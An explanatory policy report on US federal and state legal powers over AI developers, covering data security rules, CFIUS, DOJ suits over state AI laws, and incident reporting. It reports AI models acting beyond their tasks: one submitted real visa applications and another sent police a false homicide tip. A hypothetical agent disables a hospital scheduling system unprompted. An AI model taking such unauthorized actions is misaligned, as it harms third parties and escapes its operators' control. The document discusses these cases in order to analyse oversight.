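The department sets standards for handling personal data through its Data Security Program, at 28 C.F.R. Part 202. The program implements an executive order that President Biden signed in February 2024. Officials feared that foreign governments could use Americans' data to track, blackmail or profile people, or to train AI systems that would do so. The department published drafts, took public comments and issued the final rule in about ten months. The Trump administration let the rule take effect on 8 April 2025, and duties such as audits followed that October.

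The rule names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries of concern. It also restricts deals with "covered persons". These include companies based in those countries, companies at least half owned by covered parties, and people who mainly live there. An ordinary company becomes subject to the rule only when it has enough data, counted over the previous 12 months:

| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
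|---|---|
| Human genetic data | 100 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

These limits apply even if the company has encrypted the data or removed names. There is no minimum amount for certain data about government employees or sensitive government sites.

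The rule bans some deals outright. A company may not sell or license bulk data to a covered person, or give a covered person access to bulk genetic data through most kinds of commercial deal. It may hire a covered person, use one as a supplier or accept an investment from one if it meets security requirements written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. The company must then run a written compliance program, get an independent audit every year and keep records for ten years.

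A company can ask the department for a license to make an otherwise forbidden deal, or for an advisory opinion on whether the rule applies. The rule exempts some activities, including many ordinary financial transactions and some data sharing needed to get drugs approved.

Suppose a developer has health records on 12,000 Americans and wants to pay a firm in Shenzhen $3 million to label them for training an AI model. This is a supplier agreement, so the developer may go ahead if it meets the security requirements, which include masking or encrypting the records so that the firm cannot link them to individuals. The developer would need a license to sell the firm the same records. Neither restriction would normally apply if the records covered only 9,000 people.

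If the developer ignored the rule, the civil penalty could be the greater of about $378,000 and twice the value of the deal, here $6 million. The department would need to show that the developer knew, or reasonably should have known, what it was doing. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The department does not appear to have announced a penalty under the rule by early December 2026, so it is too soon to judge how well enforcement works.

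In one of the rule's examples, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' health data, and the chatbot can reproduce that data when users ask. If the company knows this and sells covered persons access to the chatbot, it can break the rule without sending them a file. A developer with foreign customers may therefore need to test whether its model leaks training data. This is a rare case in which the department's own rules make a model's behavior legally important before anyone has been harmed.

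The authority for the rule comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes mostly from abroad. The President may then regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Without needing a new data law from Congress, Biden extended an existing emergency over foreign threats to American technology and told the Attorney General to write the rule.

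In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the 1977 law does not authorize tariffs. The data rule is less vulnerable to legal challenge because the statute expressly allows the President to ban and restrict transactions with foreign parties. But the President must renew the emergency every year, so a future administration could end the program much more easily than it could repeal a statute.

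### Foreign investment

A foreign company could buy an American developer instead of resorting to smuggling or data deals. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews such purchases for national security risks. The Treasury Department chairs the committee and writes its rules, and the Justice Department is one of its nine voting members.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review a deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also review some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets. Companies must notify CFIUS of certain deals in advance. The first review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add 45 days or slightly more.

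Officials on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) assess what a foreign buyer could do to national security and how vulnerable the business is. They do not need to show that the buyer has broken a law. If they find a risk, they can negotiate an agreement that limits it, for example by keeping foreign staff away from a developer's model weights or requiring a security officer whom the government approves. The Justice Department often helps negotiate and monitor these agreements. Only the President can block a deal, but most companies abandon one when they learn that CFIUS will recommend blocking it.

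CFIUS reviewed an investment by G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, in Cerebras, a Californian company that makes AI chips. The review delayed Cerebras's plan to sell shares to the public. The committee cleared the investment in March 2025, after the companies changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares.

CFIUS can also penalize a company that breaks its agreement. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, a wireless carrier with a German parent, for failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly. For newer agreements, the maximum penalty is at least $5 million per violation and can be as high as the value of the deal. If a company defies a presidential order to undo a purchase, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce the order.

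An agreement with CFIUS can last for years and bind a company before any harm occurs, so it is closer to supervision than anything prosecutors can impose on a company they do not suspect of wrongdoing. But developers funded entirely by Americans do not have to negotiate these agreements.

### Why a foreign link is necessary

In practice, these powers depend almost entirely on where chips, data, secrets or money are going. For example, a developer might train a model that can help attack a power grid and release it to paying customers in the United States. The department could not use any of these powers to delay the release if the developer bought its chips legally, stole nothing, kept its data in the country and had no foreign investors. The department could use them to seek a penalty against a developer for letting a contractor in Shenzhen read health records, but not for skipping every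 safety test on the model it trained with those records.

The government can use national security law against an American developer, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but that dispute is about what the military buys. Some security measures also serve purposes beyond national security. Strong protection for model weights keeps out criminals as well as Chinese spies, and a company that tracks every chip it sells knows more about who is training large models.

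The data rule is evidence on whether the department could regulate AI. To carry it out, the department wrote detailed requirements, set numerical thresholds, created a licensing system and required audits of companies it did not suspect of wrongdoing. It did so quickly after a President ordered it to, using emergency powers in an old statute. A similar rule for domestic AI models would need a new law, because those powers apply only where there is a foreign interest.

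The department would also need technical help. It relied on the cybersecurity agency to write the security requirements for personal data, even though good security practice in that area is fairly well established. Prosecutors would need even more help to decide how developers should test a model for dangerous abilities.

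## The department's court cases over state AI laws and AI companies

The department also represents the federal government in court, and in that role it can narrow the oversight that others exercise over AI developers. During 2026 its lawyers helped xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, challenge two state AI laws, and they sided with OpenAI and Microsoft in a copyright case against the two companies. They also defended the Pentagon against Anthropic, which had asked for limits on how the military used its models.

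### From an executive order to an injunction

Executive Order 14365, President Trump's December 2025 order on AI policy, binds federal officials but not the states. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* notes that state AI laws stay in force until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Trump therefore told federal agencies to pressure the states through lawsuits and funding.

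The Commerce Department was to publish a review of state AI laws by 11 March 2026 and flag the "onerous" ones. S&P Global Market Intelligence described the review as a road map for the AI Litigation Task Force, which Pam Bondi set up that January. Commerce was also to restrict flagged states' access to billions of dollars in broadband funding, so a state could lose some of that access over its AI law even if no court ruled against the law. Under Bondi's memo to Department of Justice staff, the task force consults the White House counsel and the President's advisers on AI, science and economic policy about which laws to challenge.

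Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a process in which Commerce refers a state law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. The law firm expects progress to be slow. Colorado's AI law was an obvious first target even without a referral, because it was the only state AI law Trump had singled out in the order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*.

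The department can enter a dispute by suing the state or by joining a company's suit. It can also file a statement of interest, which gives the judge the government's view without making the government a party. Joining a company's suit is often easier than starting one, because a company that has to obey the law can readily show that the law harms it. To sue on its own, the department must point to some harm to the federal government.

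To stop a law before trial, the challenger needs a preliminary injunction. It must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that an injunction would be fair to both sides and in the public interest. Even if the court grants the injunction, the ruling covers only one state's law.

### Preemption and interstate commerce

Bondi's memo gives two specific grounds for suing, preemption by federal regulations and interference with interstate commerce, and both are weak against most state AI laws.

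Preemption requires a federal law. Congress can override state rules explicitly, or regulate a subject so thoroughly that states cannot add rules of their own. A federal law also overrides a state law that conflicts with it, for example because a company cannot obey both. But Congress has passed no general law on AI safety or AI discrimination, and the President's policy cannot substitute for one. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), a case about workers who used other people's Social Security numbers, the Supreme Court explained that federal laws override state law, but the enforcement priorities of federal officials do not.

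A federal agency's regulations can override state law only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. In the order, Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. He also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful answers. Both agencies would have to rely on broad readings of statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, and judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 still cited Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed.

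The commerce argument rests on the Constitution and does not need a federal statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have long held that this also limits what states can do on their own. Courts nearly always strike down state laws that favor local companies over outsiders. State AI laws generally treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger has to argue that the law burdens the rest of the country too much.

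That argument became harder to make after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the producers said California was in effect regulating farms across the country. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is presumed invalid if it affects conduct in other states, and the producers lost 5–4.

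An AI developer would similarly complain that it trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state sets the rules for everyone. After *Ross*, it would also need to show that the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds the local benefits, an older test that six justices preserved. Its strongest challenge would be to a law that made it retrain its model, because training a separate version for each state could be ruinously expensive. A law that only requires notices or documents would be much harder to challenge, because the developer can write those for one state without changing anything elsewhere.

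### The Colorado case

In Colorado, the department did not rely on either ground Bondi had named. The state's law, SB 24-205 of 2024, covered AI systems that play a large part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and similar matters. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, give their customers documents about each system's risks, and tell the state attorney general if they learned that a system had discriminated. Companies using the systems had to assess the systems' effects and notify the people affected. Lawmakers had already postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026.

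xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April. The department moved to join the suit on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) based its case on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. That choice may have been partly practical, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join equal protection suits about race or sex that are of general public importance.

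The department argued that the law pushed developers to discriminate by requiring them to prevent even unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes. It also objected to the law's exemption for systems that companies use to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

Suppose a lending model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, although race is not one of its inputs. The department's theory is that the developer will protect itself by adjusting scores by race until the gap closes, and that a state may not push it to do that. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this theory some support. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better on it. But a developer could also reduce the gap by dropping a factor, such as postcode,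 that turns out to be a poor predictor of repayment. It could do this without treating any applicant differently because of race.

The theory could also endanger federal law. Congress wrote liability for unintended discriminatory effects into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognized the same kind of liability in housing law in 2015, while warning against using it to impose quotas. If Colorado's duty violates equal protection, those federal rules would seem to violate it too.

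The exemption in Colorado's law is easier to challenge, because the Supreme Court now permits racial preferences only in very narrow circumstances. Colorado could reply that the Fourteenth Amendment restricts states, not private companies, and that exempting private conduct from a law is different from requiring it. Even if the department won, a judge could strike down only the exemption, which would leave developers with the same duties or slightly more.

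xAI's own complaint was broader. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) counts six constitutional claims, mainly about free speech and equal protection. The company argued that building a model is an "expressive act", and that Colorado was forcing it to change its training data and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) to suit the state's views.

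Courts have not settled how far free speech protects AI models. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that a website expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show, but it left open whether this applies to feeds that only follow users' behavior. In 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. xAI's argument fits a chatbot better than it fits the lending and hiring tools that Colorado regulated. The Supreme Court has explained that a law against racist hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a law about speech, and a biased hiring score is a similar case.

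Free speech claims may do better against disclosure rules. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because that requirement forced them to state opinions on controversial subjects. A state can much more easily defend a rule that makes companies report system failures than one that makes them explain what they consider discriminatory.

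No judge has ruled on any of these arguments in the Colorado case. On the day the department stepped in, it joined xAI and Weiser in asking the court to pause the suit because lawmakers might soon change the law. Three days later, a court order stopped Colorado from enforcing the law until the court rules on a request by xAI for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, LawFuel reports, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The replacement significantly scaled back the original, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*.

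The department can claim some credit for that result, but probably not most of it. Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original law, and in March, before xAI sued, he published a plan to remove its bias audits. The suit may have hurried lawmakers who were already negotiating.

The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the state attorney general scheduled a hearing on its detailed rules for 26 October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. But the pause also covers the new law, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains, and xAI has 28 days after the rules are final to ask for an injunction. If Colorado finished its rules on 15 December, for example, xAI could wait until 12 January. If the judge then ruled on 1 June, companies would face no penalties for anything they did up to 15 June. The law could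 therefore go unenforced for months after its start date, even though no court has found it unconstitutional.

The suit was still pending in October and could also end without a decision. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, notes that the replacement law removes many of the disputed provisions and may leave the court with little or nothing to decide.

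### Minnesota and the other states

In August 2026 the department entered a second xAI case, over a Minnesota law against "nudification". The law forbids websites and software makers from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image, with penalties of up to $500,000. According to xAI's complaint, a company can be liable even if it neither knew about the image nor intended it. The law is therefore a rare example of a rule about what an AI product does, and it avoids the difficulty of proving intent that prosecutors face under federal criminal law.

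xAI argues that the law restricts speech because of its content, which a state may do only for a compelling reason and with a narrowly drafted rule. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) dislikes nudification apps but agrees that the law was not narrowly tailored. The department was more cautious than in Colorado. It filed a statement of interest on 18 August that took no position on an injunction, Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports. It argued instead that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Neither point makes a state law invalid. States often go further than Congress, and slower growth is a policy concern.

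Judge Donovan Frank refused the injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed before suing. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks these cases. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the suit continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The free speech argument has so far had more success than the preemption or commerce arguments, though the appeals court has not made a final ruling on it.

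As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have sued any other state over an AI law or joined a suit against one. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues suggested in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's intervention could encourage private companies to bring more challenges. That would help the department, which is short of staff, because the companies would pay for most of the work.

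Despite the campaign, states were regulating AI more by June, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate harms (StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026)).

States can also avoid the task force's best arguments by using older laws. On 14 October, eight states filed coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). They sued under ordinary consumer protection statutes, which apply to every company. The department would struggle to call such a statute an AI regulation, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

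### One national standard, or none

The administration has a reasonable case for a single set of rules. A developer usually sells the same model in all 50 states, so 50 different laws can mean 50 legal reviews of one product. Google can afford that more easily than a start-up with ten employees. A single large state can also in effect set policy for people who can't vote in its elections. And where states define the same term differently, a company may spend money on paperwork that doesn't improve safety.

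These are arguments for a federal law, which the department cannot pass. If it persuades a judge to strike down a state's rule on AI hiring tools, no federal rule would replace it. Companies would still have to obey general discrimination law, but they would no longer have to test and document the tools in advance. The loss would be greater if the department succeeded against California or New York. Both states require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and no federal law imposes either duty.

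Many state officials would accept a national standard. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). One of them was Keith Ellison, the defendant in xAI's Minnesota suit. He and the department disagree largely about what should happen until Congress acts. The states have the stronger position here, because a company facing conflicting rules can at least comply with the strictest one, while a person harmed by an AI system has no federal rule to rely on.

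### The OpenAI copyright filing

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, alleging that they had trained AI models on millions of its articles without permission. The companies say this is fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying, depending partly on its purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

On 1 September 2026 the department filed a statement of interest supporting the AI companies. The administration had said that courts should decide whether training is fair use. The filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, which advise the government on such questions. Senior department officials signed it, but no career antitrust lawyer did. In *Democrats probe DOJ's role in OpenAI copyright fight*, Fischer (2026) reported in November that seven House Democrats, led by Chellie Pingree of Maine, had prepared a letter to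 Attorney General Blanche about possible bias. They asked for the drafts of the statement and the names of any outside companies that had helped with it by the end of the month.

The letter does not prove any impropriety. A statement of interest does not bind the judge, and the government may change its position on copyright. Members of the minority party cannot compel the department to reply, but Democrats are about to take control of Congress, and their committee chairs will then be able to issue subpoenas.

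Copyright suits are one of the few ways for outsiders to obtain an AI developer's records, though copyright law does not make AI models safer. In the New York Times case, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. If courts accept the companies' view of fair use, fewer such suits will reach the stage where developers must hand over records.

### The Anthropic designation

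The department's dispute with Anthropic began when the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, and the department defended it in both.

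The courts disagreed, partly because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

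That reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because any developer that updates its models or runs them on its own computers can influence how they behave. Developers need some of that control to fix faults or block dangerous uses, but those that sell to the military now have a reason to give it up, or at least to avoid arguing about it in public. The Pentagon is still entitled to worry that a supplier might switch off a model during a war. It could address that risk by writing guarantees into the contract or buying from someone else, without labeling the company a threat.

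On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. A majority of the court's active judges would have to agree, and appeals courts grant few of these requests. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

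## Gaps in what federal law can require of AI developers

A federal agency can issue orders to a private company only if a statute allows it. Congress has written few statutes with AI models in mind, so officials have to rely on older laws, which apply more easily to a model that is being sold than to one still in training.

### One model at six stages

Suppose Fernhill, the invented developer from earlier examples, trains a model called Larch for four months on chips it bought legally. Its engineers then use Larch to write the company's own software. In safety tests, Larch breaks into a well-defended practice network in 3 of 20 attempts, and Fernhill releases it anyway to customers in the United States and abroad. Two months later, an agent running on Larch enters a hospital group's scheduling system without anyone telling it to and disables the system for two days. Fernhill adds a filter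 and keeps selling the model. It has no federal contracts or foreign investors, and its shares are not listed.

These are the federal bodies that could act at each stage under the law in force in December 2026:

| Stage | Demand information | Set a standard | Order a change | Stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | FTC | None | None | None |
| Internal use | FTC | None | None | None |
| Testing | FTC; CAISI if Fernhill agrees | None | FTC, in theory | FTC, in theory |
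| Release | FTC; Commerce, for exports | Commerce, for exports; FTC, by a slow rulemaking | FTC, if it proves a violation | Commerce, for foreign users |
| Serious incident | FTC; Justice Department, if it suspects a crime | None | A judge, if the FTC or the department shows a violation | A judge, on the same condition |
| Aftermath | FTC; Justice Department, if it suspects a crime | FTC, for Fernhill alone, if it proves a violation | FTC, on the same condition | FTC, in severe cases |

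The FTC's powers come from the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, and the Commerce Department's come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Justice Department would need a possible offense, such as fraud or hacking, to act. Export rules could also apply before release if Fernhill's foreign staff had access to Larch, but the rules matter most once customers abroad can use it.

The information column is the fullest because section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order a company to answer written questions even when it doesn't suspect a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that the FTC may demand reports just to check that a company is obeying the law. In September 2025, the agency used section 6(b) to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they measured the harm that companion chatbots might do to children. It could send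 Fernhill similar questions while Larch was still in training. Fernhill would have to answer in writing, but FTC staff have no right to make routine visits to its laboratory, and the Act does not require a developer to run safety tests to produce answers.

In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have required regular reports. A future president could try to restore the requirement without a new AI statute, as long as Congress has renewed the relevant part of the Act.

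### No required test, license, report or recall

No federal law requires Fernhill to test Larch for hacking ability or to delay its release because of the results. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers can decline to take part, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Fernhill does not need a federal license to release Larch either, though it might if it built Larch into a medical device, because the Food and Drug Administration reviews many such devices before they go on sale. Federal law can therefore be stricter about AI inside one product than about a general model with thousands of uses.

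If the agent exposed patients' records during the break-in, health privacy law may require the hospital group to report it to the government. Fernhill has no similar duty. Federal rules on cyber incidents mostly concern attacks on the reporting company's own systems. A 2022 law provides for reports within 72 hours from companies in critical infrastructure, and listed companies must tell investors about an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The investor rule could soon cover more developers, since Anthropic filed in October to list its shares. But a developer whose model damages someone else's computers may have nothing to report under either rule.

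In October 2026 the White House tried to create a broader duty by announcing it. Anthropic had told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and searched for the real one when the practice form failed to load. The State Department processed none of the applications. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

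The Super Intelligence Force, the White House group that Jay Clayton leads, responded that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, which it called "not optional". The statement did not explain how the government would enforce the duty or what the penalty would be, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out. The group also has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Ignoring the announcement therefore does not in itself break federal law.

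Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. It assigned Emil Michael of the Pentagon to design a reporting system. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents, which Hoefer describes as voluntary.

Developers have practical reasons to cooperate anyway, because Michael's department buys AI models and Andrew Ferguson, another leader of the group, runs the FTC. But Ferguson's role also gives them reason for caution, since a report to the group could become evidence in an FTC investigation. The administration may have noticed this problem. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that in November the group advised agencies to limit liability for at least 12 months for companies that disclose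 incidents. This is fairly weak evidence, because the source is a software vendor's news post.

No federal body can simply recall Larch, either. The government can order a carmaker to recall cars with dangerous driving software, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of many household goods. But the commission's statute covers "articles", which probably does not include a model used over the internet. Fernhill could easily carry out a recall by switching Larch off if the model ran only on its own computers, but if customers had downloaded the weights, a recall order would come too late for many copies.

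### The order that took two models offline

The government has stopped a release once, using export law. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the models. Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that Commerce issued the order and that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Anthropic has since released newer versions.

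Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that it did not specify the security concerns. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", the Associated Press reported.

Export law is well suited to this kind of sudden order. Commerce can require an individual company to get a license for a particular item without first writing a rule for the whole industry. Congress has also exempted most export decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Commerce did not have to show that Anthropic had done anything wrong, or publish a test that the models had failed, so other developers learned little about how to avoid a similar order.

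Like the Justice Department's national security powers, Commerce's export power requires a foreign link, so Commerce could not stop Fernhill from selling Larch if it sold only to customers it had verified as American citizens. In practice, few developers could sell that way, so the threat of an export order gives officials considerable informal influence over releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further, suggesting that a Senate bill to license models would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

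### What the FTC can demand and what it must prove

The FTC has the widest authority over the rest of Fernhill's conduct, because section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in nearly every industry. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, which it had opened that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents.

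On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. It wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and it plans to make senior executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). If a company refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal judge to enforce the demand.

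*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Section 5 generally applies to organizations that operate for profit, so the FTC would have trouble suing a genuine nonprofit. The FTC can still demand METR's evidence about other companies, which may be more useful than suing METR.

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices. If Fernhill's website promised that the company never releases a model that can break into well-defended networks, the test results would give the FTC a strong basis for a deception case. If the website said nothing about hacking, the FTC would probably have to argue that selling Larch was unfair.

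A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court applied this test to a website that let people create checks without properly confirming that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used the site to write checks on strangers' accounts. The court held the company responsible even though it had not meant to help the fraudsters and the victims were not its customers.

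The patients who missed treatment because of Larch similarly could not have avoided the harm, and most had probably never heard of Fernhill. The company would argue that Larch's benefits to thousands of customers outweigh one break-in. The FTC could answer that a cheap monitoring system would have stopped the agent while preserving nearly all those benefits. But Neovi's business made fraud unusually easy, and a judge might see a general-purpose model differently.

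Because the test covers likely as well as actual injury, the FTC could in theory challenge dangerous testing before anyone is hurt, but it would need good evidence that harm was likely. Larch's 3-in-20 success rate against a practice network shows that it can attack, but is much weaker evidence that it will attack a real hospital.

If the FTC succeeds in a case, it can force a company to stop using an AI system, at least as part of a settlement. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms built from users' pictures, and in 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security.

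Orders have to be precise, however. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to keep "reasonable" data security, because the order did not identify what the laboratory had to stop doing. An order requiring Fernhill to run a reasonable safety program could fail for the same reason. The FTC would do better to require specific measures, such as keeping hacking tests off the internet, but it would need engineers to write them, and they could soon be out of date.

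The FTC could also write a rule for the whole industry. Congress requires the agency to show that a deceptive or unfair practice is widespread, publish drafts, and hold hearings if people ask for them, a process that usually takes years. The agency has also become warier of restricting AI. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation.

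### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has much more technical expertise than the FTC but cannot require developers to submit their models for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two testing agreements in August 2024, giving the center access to their major new models before and after release.

If Fernhill agreed to a test, CAISI might find weaknesses that the company's own team had missed. It could warn Fernhill and other agencies but could not delay the release. Fernhill could also refuse to provide a version of the model without safeguards, though testing such a version is often the best way to measure what a model can do. CAISI does not need permission to test models whose weights anyone can download. In 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, without a testing agreement. American developers that keep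 their weights private are therefore harder for CAISI to examine than some of their Chinese rivals.

### The terms of the Accord

The Accord asks developers to check themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It sets out four layers of control:

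- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

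The Accord covers training and internal use, where federal law is weakest, but it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the Accord refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations, and that Amodei called it "a start".

The original text had no deadlines. In early December the six companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

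The companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due, which is an awkward order. Each company will write its own minimum standards, so an auditor could approve a developer for following weak ones. The Accord calls for the signatories to meet regularly and agree on common standards, which could help if the companies publish them. Microsoft, Amazon and Fernhill are not among the six signatories.

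A signatory does not break the law by missing a deadline, but it may violate the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices if it falsely tells customers it has hired an independent auditor. The more the companies advertise their compliance, the more claims the FTC will be able to examine for deception.

### The frontier laws of California and New York

California and New York have turned some of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027.

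| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Much the same group |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
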